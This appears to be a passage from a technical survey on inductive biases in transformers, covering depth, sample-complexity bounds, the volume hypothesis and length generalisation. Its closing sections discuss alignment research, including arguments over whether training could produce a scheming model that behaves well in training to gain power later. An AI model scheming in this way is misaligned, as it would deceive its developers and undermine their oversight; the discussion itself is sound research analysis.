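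Peters and colleagues proved a general version for functions chosen at random from all functions of n bits. When n is large and p is the chance of a flip, the best predictor for corrupted strings has an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2+(1-p)^2}\right).$$

Without noise, this is 0.5n, the sensitivity of the original function. It falls to about 0.43n at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 0.24n at 30 per cent.

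Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because under this noise the best predictor for each is the function itself. Transformers often learned sparse versions of both from corrupted strings. On sparse majority with 2,000 training examples, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels. On 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings but typically failed on clean ones. They did worse when the best predictor was much less sensitive than the original function.

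Simplicity bias may not be the cause of those failures. A network that minimises its error on corrupted strings will favour whichever function predicts them best, whether or not it has a bias towards simple functions. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues designed a function that predicted the corrupted data almost as well as a much less sensitive alternative did. The transformers learned the alternative. Some learned the original function instead when the loss included a term that rewarded sensitivity, but this worked only within a narrow range of strengths for the term. (The paper's abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula in the text rewards it.) LSTMs also failed to learn the original function, but they memorised the training data instead.

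This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity can determine which of two functions a network learns when both fit almost equally well. The setting is artificial, since the flips were independent, the strings were uniformly random and the effect often needed high noise rates. Sanford and colleagues' pointer experiment had no noise in its inputs, so this noise-dependent effect cannot explain the four-layer network's failure at three hops.

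### Biases tuned to single tasks

If some tasks call for simple functions and others for complex ones, a single bias may not suit them all. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* tests this by changing the two main non-linear functions in a GPT-2-style transformer, the activation function and the softmax in attention. The first stage learns the shapes of these functions for one task, along with the network's weights. It fits the shapes on held-out examples, across several networks with different random seeds, so that they do not suit only one set of weights. The second stage keeps the shapes fixed and trains a new network from scratch on the same task or another.

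The tuned designs learned two small algorithmic tasks, four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, two to three times as fast as the standard transformer. On some algorithmic tasks, they also reached high accuracy on new inputs where the standard transformer had fitted the training data but generalised poorly. Their results varied less between seeds.

These gains rarely carried over to other tasks. A design tuned for addition also helped with adding reversed numbers, but many designs did worse than the standard transformer outside the task they were tuned for. On English text and computer code, tuning gave only small gains, though these carried over much better between datasets. The standard transformer therefore seems closer to a good compromise for text and code than for algorithmic tasks. All the networks were small, and no design was tuned for several algorithmic tasks at once,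 so a better compromise may exist.

In the experiment, the depth for each task was chosen using the standard transformer and stayed the same when the non-linear steps changed, so the gains on algorithmic tasks came without extra layers. Making a similar change to a shallow network that generalises poorly from limited data could show whether it needs more layers or only a different bias. The four-layer pointer network would suit this test, because four layers are enough to follow three hops.

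## Whether the preference comes from the architecture or from gradient descent

Measurements on networks with random weights show which functions an architecture favours before training. Gradient descent may add further preferences, and extra layers could change either kind. Classical learning theory accounts for neither. It bounds the error on new inputs by counting the functions a network could compute, and for the pointer networks the resulting bounds are useless.

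### Counting parameters

The simplest such bound applies to a learner that chooses from a finite set H of functions and finds one that fits all n training examples. A function with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that any such function in H fits them all is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

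$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the invented task with lists of four numbers, H might contain only two rules, following the pointer and copying the last number. With ten training lists and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is 0.37. Copying the last number has an error rate of 0.56, which is above the bound, so one can be 95 per cent confident that a rule that fits all ten lists is the correct one. If H contains all 4²⁵⁶ ways of answering the 256 possible lists, the bound is about 36, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

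The same happens with the pointer networks. At 32 bits per parameter, W parameters have 2^(32W) possible settings, which makes ln|H| about 22.2W.

| | Four layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 809,984 | 1,206,528 |
| ln\|H\| | 18.0 million | 26.8 million |
| Error bound with 1,000 sequences | 17,966 | 26,762 |
| Error bound with 3.2 million sequences | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The six-layer network learned to follow 16 hops from 3.2 million fresh sequences, but even that many are too few for a meaningful bound on its error. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 per cent would take about 268 million.

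The bound is so loose because it must hold for every function that fits the data, including one that memorises the 1,000 sequences and gets all others wrong. It does not depend on which function training tends to find, so the six-layer network's higher bound is no reason to expect it to generalise worse.

### Worst-case bounds for transformers

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, examined how depth affects the worst case. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which a network can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers with suitable weights. The amount of data needed to guarantee a low error grows in proportion to it. For L layers, W parameters and inputs of T tokens, they proved that the VC dimension is at most of the order of

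$$L\,W\log(TW),$$

and that some transformers nearly reach this limit. If the number of parameters stays fixed, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the worst-case data requirement.

The proof that some transformers come close to the limit uses chained look-ups. The input holds a table of possible answer patterns, and the weights determine which entry each layer retrieves. Each look-up lets the network match about log T more arbitrary labels. So chaining look-ups, which helps a transformer follow pointers, can also help it memorise.

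The theorem assumes weights of unlimited precision and attention only to the best-matching positions. With W weights of 32 bits each, the VC dimension cannot exceed 32W at any depth, because each combination of answers needs its own setting of the weights. The extra factor for depth may therefore matter little in practice.

### Replacing gradient descent with random guesses

A better bound would take into account which function the learner is likely to choose. This is easiest for guess and check, which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. Guess and check uses no gradients, so any preference among the solutions that fit must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

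In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used this method to support the volume hypothesis: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that do not. The volume of a set of settings is the probability that a randomly drawn setting belongs to it. If the hypothesis is right, gradient descent may generalise well simply because most settings that fit the data do.

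Suppose a random draw computes the correct function with probability p. Guess and check then reaches an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples satisfies

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here ln(1/p) replaces ln|H|, so functions that many weight settings compute need fewer examples. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) applied this bound to transformers in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*. They assumed that a narrow "teacher" transformer computes the correct function. A larger "student" also computes it if some of its weights copy the teacher's and others are zero, so that nothing interferes with the copy. The remaining weights can take any value. If B weights must be exactly right and each has q possible values, p is at least q^(−B).

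Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, extended the result to transformers that give an answer at every position. Leaving out constants, they obtained

$$B \sim L_tD_t^2 + D_sD_t(L_s+L_t)+|\Sigma|D_s,$$

where L is the number of layers, D the width and |Σ| the number of different tokens, with t for the teacher and s for the student. Counting parameters would give L_sD_s² for the layers instead. An unneeded layer costs less than its full number of parameters, because it only has to leave the teacher's part of each vector alone.

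If a teacher of width 16 could follow three hops, an unneeded layer with the dimensions of the pointer networks would need only about 10,256 of its 198,272 parameters fixed. Even with this large saving, the layer would add about 227 to the error bound at 32 bits per weight and 1,000 sequences, which is still too much. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicts how data requirements scale but does not yet give realistic numbers.

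Depth can lower this bound only if the extra layers allow a smaller teacher. That might happen at 16 hops, where a four-layer teacher would probably have to be very wide. At three hops, both pointer networks can contain a four-layer teacher, and the deeper network's two extra layers mostly increase B.

The proof also counts only one way of placing the teacher inside the student. As calculated earlier, the three-hop procedure fits into six layers in 15 ways and into four layers in one. Counting all 15 would lower ln(1/p) by at most ln 15, or 2.7, whereas the two unneeded layers raise the proof's upper bound on ln(1/p) by about 455,000. The proof may greatly overstate the effect of unneeded layers. Still, a 15-fold increase in probability is tiny on this scale, so if the extra arrangements helped, it was probably by making the procedure easier for gradient descent to find.

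### How depth changes gradient descent in linear networks

Depth adds no expressivity to linear networks, so they offer the clearest case in which it changes what gradient descent prefers.

A typical task is to fill in the missing entries of a table. Suppose a 2 × 2 table has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 2 and an unknown number in its second. Any number is consistent with the known entries, but choosing 4 makes the second row twice the first, so a single pattern describes the whole table. Any matrix is a sum of such patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so the table completed with 4 has rank one. Gradient descent on a single matrix that starts at zero would leave the unknown entry at 0, because changing it doesn't affect the training loss.

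Products of matrices behave differently. In the simplest version, N equal numbers w multiply to give σ = w^N. Changing one factor affects the product in proportion to the other factors, so gradient descent moves each factor at a rate proportional to w^(N−1). Adding up the effects of all N factors gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\,g,$$

where g measures how strongly the loss pushes σ upwards. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) derived the same rate for each singular value of a product of N matrices whose weights start small and balanced across the layers. With g = 1, the rates are:

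| Number of factors | Growth at σ = 0.01 | Growth at σ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 4 | 1,000 |

When a matrix is learned as a product of two or more factors, its large singular values grow much faster than its small ones. Training can therefore fit the data with a few strong patterns before the weak ones become noticeable, which favours low-rank solutions. This regularisation is implicit because the loss has no penalty on rank. Going from two factors to four makes the ratio of the growth rates ten times as large, but adding any number of further factors can at most multiply it by ten again.

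This mechanism probably doesn't explain the pointer result. An attention head multiplies its query and key matrices, but adding layers to the transformer doesn't add factors to that product. Skip connections also prevent a stack of layers from acting as a plain product. Besides, there is no evidence that following three pointers is a low-rank function in the relevant sense.

### Depth and width in matrix factorisation

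Depth can favour low rank even without gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied guess and check on products of matrices, sometimes with an activation function between them. The task was to recover a low-rank matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. In the experiments, the matrix was 5 × 5 with rank one. The 15 measurements left 10 of the 25 dimensions undetermined, and the test measured the error in those 10.

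The first theorem shows that, as the matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the training data. Each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent random numbers. The measurements then contain no information about the rest of the matrix. The theorem covers linear networks and those with certain activation functions, such as tanh. An earlier proof guarantees that gradient descent generalises well in two-layer linear networks of any width, if the initial weights are small enough and the measurements are suitable. In wide networks of this kind, gradient descent is therefore provably better than guess and check.

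The second theorem concerns depth in linear networks. If the true matrix has rank one, the chance that a fitting guess generalises poorly is at most a constant divided by the number of layers. The proof has three main steps:

1. Multiplying many random matrices makes the largest singular value dominate. If each multiplication shrank the second-largest to 70 per cent of its previous size relative to the largest, ten multiplications would leave it at 3 per cent. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one.
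2. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank two at most. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of such matrices, so two rank-one matrices with similar measurements must be similar themselves.
3. A deep product that fits the measurements is therefore usually close to the true matrix. The proof also has to show that fitting guesses do not become so rare with depth that the exceptions dominate.

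The experiments agreed with both theorems. In two-layer networks, the test loss of guess and check rose with width to chance level, while gradient descent did well at every width. In networks of width five with up to ten layers, guess and check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. Results were similar for linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU networks, although gradient descent did worse with Leaky ReLU in the width experiment. Each result is a median over eight trials.

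Here, extra layers provably create a useful preference without gradient descent, but it is useful because it happens to match the answer. A deep random product is almost always close to rank one, so the same preference could hurt if the true matrix had several equally strong patterns. Unlike the width theorem, the depth theorem also requires rescaling the weights so that the product always has the same size.

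### Small image classifiers

Peleg and Hein (2024) reached a different conclusion about depth in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They compared small networks trained by gradient descent with randomly drawn networks that fitted the same data. Greater width improved only the trained networks, so they attributed that benefit to gradient descent. They attributed the harm from greater depth to the architecture, because both kinds generalised worse as depth increased. According to Alexander and colleagues, Peleg and Hein hedged the finding on depth because other features of the experiments might have caused it.

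The two studies differ in network and task. A bias towards low rank helps to recover a rank-one matrix, but it need not help a classifier recognise images. Peleg and Hein's result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem doesn't extend to all deep networks.

The amount of data may also explain a related disagreement over whether random guessing can match gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and two classes, whereas a study that supported the volume hypothesis used far more data. Plain guessing is impractical for larger problems, since a network that answered at random among ten classes would fit 30 images about once in 10³⁰ draws.

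Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, and restricted every weight to +1 or −1 to make this feasible. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From these visits, it estimates how many weight settings produce each combination. The "random" columns below show the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images. The deeper network has one extra convolutional layer.

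| Images | Training set size | Random, base | Random, deeper | Gradient descent, base | Gradient descent, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 58.7% | 55.2% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 65.6% | 76.4% | 71.0% |

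For the base network, the advantage of gradient descent over typical fitting solutions fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600 on digits, and from 27.1 to 9.1 on clothing. The trend had exceptions, such as the deeper network on digits, where the advantage grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Overall, these results suggest that gradient descent contributes most when data is scarce.

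In these networks, the harm from extra depth seems to come from training rather than from the architecture, the reverse of what Peleg and Hein concluded. The extra layer adds only 324 weights to about 76,000, so the two networks are almost equal in size. With random sampling, the extra layer changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +3.9 points. With gradient descent, it lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 3.0 to 5.4 points, and it also lowered accuracy in all six with small-batch training. The results are inconclusive because many of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs, and using a single learning rate for all networks may have suited the deeper one less well. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement about depth to the choice of networks and datasets.

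Their method could in principle be applied to very small transformers that follow pointers. If six layers still beat four among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data, the advantage would come from the architecture. If the difference appeared only with gradient descent, training would have to be part of the explanation. The search took up to 645 hours for the image classifiers, so the experiment would need short strings, a small alphabet and few weights.

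### The volume of an algorithmic solution

The volume hypothesis looks less convincing on an algorithmic task. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume around trained solutions by measuring how far one could move from them in 500 random directions before the loss passed a threshold.

One of their tasks was arithmetic modulo 97, on which networks can grok. They trained on about a third of the table and extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply while the volume around the solution shrank steadily. The general solution thus had less volume around it than the earlier one, which fitted the training data without generalising, so a learner that preferred the single largest region would have kept the earlier solution.

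This is evidence that continued training can have an effect that volume does not explain. It is not conclusive, because the method measures only one region at a time, and many small regions could together have more volume than one large one. Training also used weight decay, which may have contributed to the change. The networks had a single hidden layer and no attention, so the result does not show how depth would change the volumes.

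The same method, applied to images, suggested why small training sets lead to poor solutions. Networks trained on 60,000 digits also fitted a subset of 60, but in that smaller problem they occupied much less volume than networks trained on the 60 alone. Training on the 60 was therefore unlikely to find the good solutions. When more data was added, the poor solutions no longer fitted.

If depth helps with limited data, it might do so by increasing the general solution's share of the volume. No experiment described here measures this for transformers.

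### Data built in levels

The strongest case that depth reduces the amount of data needed comes from tasks whose structure matches that of a deep network. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2024) introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. To generate an example, the model starts from a class and replaces it with a string of s features, chosen from m equivalent strings. It then replaces each feature in the same way, continuing through L levels. The network receives only the final string and has to recover the class.

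For instance, with eight classes, eight equivalent strings for each feature, strings of length two and three levels, every input has eight symbols. Generating it takes seven choices (one at the first level, two at the second and four at the third), so there are 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks needed a number of examples of the order of

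$$n_c\,m^L,$$

where n_c is the number of classes. In the example, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. For shallow networks, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the length of the input.

Deep networks can need much less data because they learn which low-level strings are interchangeable. Once a network treats equivalent strings alike, it has fewer distinct cases to learn at the next level. A few thousand examples are enough to detect which strings are interchangeable, because equivalent strings have the same statistical relationship with the class. Both architecture and training matter, since the layers let the network represent each level and gradient descent detects the statistical relationship.

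The pointer task lacks some of this structure, because its chains can lead to almost any earlier position, whereas the hierarchy always groups neighbouring symbols in the same way. Only the deep networks were convolutional, with connections that matched this grouping, so they differed from the shallow ones in more than the number of layers.

### Transformers trained on 256 words

Only the sample bounds of Yang, Rizvi-Martel, Henry and their colleagues apply to transformers, and those bounds give no reason to expect unneeded layers to help. The studies that separated architecture from gradient descent used linear, feed-forward or convolutional networks. However, Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of different depths on small datasets, with ten seeds per setting.

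They used 256 training words and kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, so unfinished training cannot explain the differences. In one task, the network had to report whether every letter of a 10- to 20-letter alphabet had appeared so far, for which they considered one layer enough. In another, it had to detect whether a string of a's and b's started with a and contained at least k alternating blocks, which takes about k − 1 layers. In the third, a version of the induction heads task, it had to list all the letters that had previously followed the current one.

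Extra layers substantially worsened accuracy on longer words in the alphabet task but sometimes improved it in the other tasks. This fits the idea that depth helps when a task needs successive steps, but the experiment does not establish it. The width stayed fixed, so deeper networks had more parameters, and some results come from only one run that fitted the training data. The test words were also longer than the training words, so the results do not show how depth affected accuracy on new words of the same length.

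Overall, the student's size mattered less than the bounds suggest, while tasks that required a larger teacher needed more or longer training words. Henry and colleagues suggest that their analysis may be too loose, or that gradient descent generalises better than guess and check. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Henry and colleagues also cite studies which found that functions transformers struggle to learn tend to occupy little volume, so the transformer architecture probably contributes some of the preference. How that contribution changes with depth is unknown.

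## Using depth to predict what a trained model will learn

Most of the experiments on depth explain a result after training. A useful prediction would identify, before training, which of the rules that fit the training examples the model will adopt, given the architecture, the data and the training procedure. For the invented task with lists of four numbers, that means predicting whether a network trained on four lists will follow the pointer, copy the last number or memorise the training examples. The random seed often affects the result, so a realistic prediction would be a probability, such as an 80% chance that the network copies the last number. This could be checked by training a hundred networks with different seeds.

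Existing theories mostly predict whether a transformer will learn a task well enough to handle larger instances of it. If they predict failure, they usually don't predict which wrong rule the network will follow.

### Algorithmic capture

Davidovich and Ringel turned success on larger instances into an exact criterion. A network captures a task if, for every small error rate δ, there are a starting size T₀ and constants P₀ and C₀ such that the following works for every larger size T. The network first trains on P₀ examples no larger than T₀. It then gets

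$$C_0\log(T/T_0)$$

further examples of sizes up to T, after which it must answer more than a share 1 − δ of new instances of size T correctly.

Suppose a network needs 100 extra examples when the input doubles from 50 to 100 tokens. Under the criterion, the number of extra examples can grow only logarithmically with input length, so the network could use about 760 to get from 50 to 10,000 tokens. If the number grew in proportion to the added length, it would need 19,900. The logarithmic limit allows for small readjustments, but not for learning the task again at each size.

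Their theory limits which tasks a transformer can capture. In one standard analysis, an infinitely wide network answers a new input X by comparing it with every training example,

$$f(X)=\sum_{\nu}\alpha_\nu K(X,X_\nu),$$

where the architecture fixes the similarity measure K and training sets the coefficients α. Davidovich and Ringel proved that a computer can estimate each similarity in a number of steps that grows as T³. If the network captures a task, this estimate is itself a method that solves most instances in about T³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task for which no such method exists is therefore out of reach, even though an infinitely wide network can represent it. Under a further assumption about how quickly finite networks approach the infinite limit, the bound falls to about T².

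Depth barely affects this bound. The power of T is the same for any fixed number of layers, although more layers make the estimate harder to compute and less accurate. The theory therefore gives no way to predict whether six layers will do better than four on a pointer task.

The experiments covered six tasks. For shortest path, the network had to give the length of the shortest route between two nodes of a graph. For minimum cut, it had to give the smallest total capacity of connections whose removal separates two nodes. For grammar recognition, it had to decide whether a set of 20 variables and their substitution rules could produce a given string.

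| Task | Layers | Captured? | Did the theory rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 2 | Yes, up to 10,000 tokens | No |
| Sorting | 2 | Yes | No |
| Finding a three-letter pattern | 3 | On average, but not in every run | No |
| Shortest path | 4, possibly 40 | No | No |
| Minimum cut | 4 and 40 | No | No |
| Grammar recognition | 12 | No | Yes |

So the theory predicted one of the three failures. The other two don't contradict it, because a model can still fail on tasks below the upper limit, but the theory doesn't explain them. An ordinary algorithm solves shortest path in only about T log T steps, well inside the limit. Minimum cut still failed with 40 layers. It is unclear whether 40 layers were also tried on shortest path, because the results caption gives 40 layers for both tasks while the appendix lists four for the "deep" shortest-path network.

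Even the successful prediction is weak evidence of an inductive bias. A transformer of fixed size performs only about T² operations on an input of length T. If grammar recognition needs more, no setting of the weights could solve it at every length, so the failure would be due to limited expressivity. It is also hard to show that the task needs more, because a quick method that works on most strings from this particular grammar would be enough for a transformer to succeed on them.

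### Short programs for transformers

An older proposal comes closer to predicting the rule itself. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) starts from RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. RASP programs can change every token separately or move information between tokens as attention does, and they contain no loops. The paper restricts RASP to a version called RASP-L, meant to contain only what a transformer can easily learn. RASP-L allows small whole numbers, and it lets a program compare positions or move to the next one, but not find the middle of the input, for example. Each line of a RASP-L program compiles into at most one transformer layer.

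The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set.

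This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by the length of a program in RASP-L, a language designed for transformers. Parity has a very short program in an ordinary programming language, but RASP-L has no loops, and Zhou and colleagues could not find a simple RASP-L program for parity.

The researchers tested the conjecture on seven tasks. Counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, copying a string without repeats and sorting all have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalised well on all four. For example, networks trained to count over sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100. The researchers had no simple program for addition, parity or copying strings with repeats, and transformers generalised poorly on these tasks. On addition and parity, the transformers did no better than chance once the input was five or more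 tokens longer than in training.

The researchers tested only seven tasks, so they might have drawn the line between easy and hard to suit the results. Their interventions are better evidence, because the conjecture suggested what to change. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order shortens the program, since each carry then depends on the digit just written. With added markers showing which digits belong together, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers this way, even with the longest possible carries. Networks that wrote the digits in the usual order failed on the same sums, but succeeded after the researchers changed only the training data, so that long carries appeared as often as short ones.

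The conjecture doesn't settle whether extra depth helps when the training set is small. It assumes that the network already performs almost perfectly on inputs like its training data, and the experiments used fresh examples throughout. It also doesn't cover networks with more layers than the program needs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the further doubt that a short program may still be hard to find, because large transformers start out mixing many computations chaotically.

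### Later tests of the conjecture

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task had no program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a variant of C-RASP, a language based on counting, and proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner selects a transformer with a nearly minimal complexity penalty from all those that give the right answers on inputs up to length n/2. If the task meets certain conditions, which C-RASP programs satisfy, the selected transformer is also right on inputs up to length n once n is large enough.

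Because the penalty includes the number of layers, this learner favours shallower networks when everything else is equal, which is roughly the opposite of the idea that spare layers help. But that preference is an assumption of the proof. Ordinary training fixes the number of layers in advance and has no such penalty.

The framework has been good at predicting whether networks generalise to longer inputs. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes two tasks proven to fall outside the C-RASP variant, parity and a "flip-flop" task in which the network must recall the last real symbol after any number of blanks. Researchers have repeatedly seen transformers fail at longer lengths on tasks that contain either one. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a transformer can represent such tasks at any given length, but longer inputs require a larger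 network or larger weights. A preference for simple solutions would then make generalisation less likely.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) comes close to predicting, before training, whether a transformer will generalise to longer strings. It gives a procedure that decides in reasonable time whether a C-RASP program exists for a given regular language, meaning one that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings on languages with such a program, and accuracy collapsed on those without one.

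*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive notion known, but notes exceptions such as PARITY_k, a family of parity tasks on which transformers fail to generalise even for small k. It explains such puzzles by noting that a guarantee for sufficiently long training inputs is of little use unless one can compute how long they must be.

RASP-L has no loops, so repeating layers is a natural way to handle the tasks it cannot express. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs with a repeated step for copying, parity and addition. Networks that adjusted their number of repetitions to the problem generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines. Here the theory did suggest a use for extra effective depth, though the number of repetitions had to grow with the input.

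### Predicting the number of layers

One version of the theory makes an exact prediction about depth. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that the layers of transformers that round most of their numbers to a fixed precision correspond to levels of counting in a C-RASP program. One level can count the a's and b's so far, but it mostly can't detect their order. To check order, a program has to count the positions that met a condition on an earlier count.

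The test uses strings of alternating blocks. The string "aabbba" has three blocks, and "aabbbab" has four. At every position, the network must report whether the string so far has k blocks. According to the theory, a network with k − 2 layers can do this for strings of every length, but one with fewer layers cannot.

The training set for each k had 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols, and the test strings had up to 400 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if it was right at every position.

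| Blocks | Layers predicted | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the predicted number | Accuracy with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% | 93% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% | 89% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% | 62% |

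This is an impressive match, clearer than most theory in this field offers. But like the depth threshold on the pointer task, it concerns expressivity. The theory predicts when a network has too few layers, and training usually found a solution when there were enough. It doesn't predict what the network one layer short learned instead, although that network still got up to 77 per cent of the strings entirely right.

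The experiment also gives some evidence about overfitting, because it reused a fixed training set for up to 25 passes. Layers beyond the predicted number neither helped nor hurt consistently, but most accuracies were already too close to 100 per cent to show a benefit. Although the training set had only 800 strings, each supplied more than 200 answers, or over 160,000 in all, compared with at most about 5,800 for three hops in the pointer experiment. Repeating the experiment with 50 or 100 strings would better test whether extra layers help.

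### Why alignment researchers want such predictions

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Developers train a model on a limited range of situations, and many aims can produce the same good behaviour there. The English sentences that fit two possible grammatical rules are ambiguous in the same way, but far more is at stake in alignment.

The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes predicting what a trained model will learn. In *Learning Theory*, AISI asks which choices of architecture and optimiser most strongly tilt a model towards helpful or deceptive behaviour, and how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights. It also wants to find the simplest toy settings in which training will most probably produce a model that fails harmfully on new inputs. Studying depth could help answer these questions, but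 AISI does not claim that depth is the important variable.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a preference for simple solutions can itself be dangerous. They use a result from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to solutions in the light of the data. Compare a simple solution u with a more complex solution v that fits better. Leaving out small terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is

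$$(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log n-(\ell_u-\ell_v)\,n,$$

where n is the number of examples, ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of complexity, which is low when many nearby weight settings work about equally well.

If the complexities differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, the result with 1,000 examples is 5 ln(1,000) − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 34.5 − 10 = 24.5, which overwhelmingly favours the simple solution, u. With 10,000 examples it is about 46 − 100 = −54, which favours the better-fitting solution, v. The preference switches at roughly 4,200 examples. If v is what the developers wanted and u is a crude substitute, training on too little data could produce u even though v fits better.

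More worryingly, when both solutions fit equally well, the formula's second term is zero and the simpler solution's advantage keeps growing with n, so more examples of the same kind only strengthen it. To reverse this, developers would need examples on which the two solutions behave differently.

Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this is an analogy for how networks train. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support it with a study of small transformers that first approached a simple solution, which generalised, and later moved to a more complex one, which had memorised. Simplicity was an advantage there, and it becomes a danger only if the intended behaviour is more complex than some harmful alternative. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is likely, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that a shortcut could ignore. That is plausible, but nobody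 can yet measure the complexity of "human values" in a network's weights or say how two extra layers would change it.

They also respond to the view that trial and error will be enough for alignment, as it has been for building capable models. They argue that engineers have tended to need theory when they pushed a technology far beyond its normal conditions, as with high-pressure steam engines.

### Counting and simplicity arguments for scheming

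The most discussed harmful alternative is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) concludes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting scheming rests on a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, because doing so protects its chance to pursue them afterwards. Far fewer goals match what the developers intended. If training selects any model that performs well, a schemer would therefore seem the more likely result.

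A related argument is that some of the many possible goals should be simpler to represent than the intended one, so a simplicity bias would favour them. Carlsmith finds this much less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the difference in simplicity seems small. A large network that already represents many concepts may need very little extra to make one of them its goal instead of another.

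Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. In the invented example, training on four of the 256 possible lists does not determine the answers for the other 252, so 4²⁵² functions fit the data, and only one of them follows the pointer on every list. A function picked at random from these would be right on about a quarter of new lists. Real networks often do far better on new inputs, so training evidently does not pick among fitting functions with equal probability.

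This is a good objection to counting functions or goals as if each were equally likely. A defender can instead base each one's probability on the share of weight settings that produce it, as in the guess-and-check experiments, or on how easily gradient descent reaches it. The argument then depends on a measurement that no one has made for schemers, so it gives much less reason to expect them.

But the reply doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Networks that do well on ordinary test inputs have avoided one kind of bad solution, and a schemer would do well on those inputs too. Whether scheming is likely depends on which solution training tends to produce when several fit both the training and the test data. In small experiments on English grammar, transformers have learned different solutions depending on the data and sometimes on the random seed.

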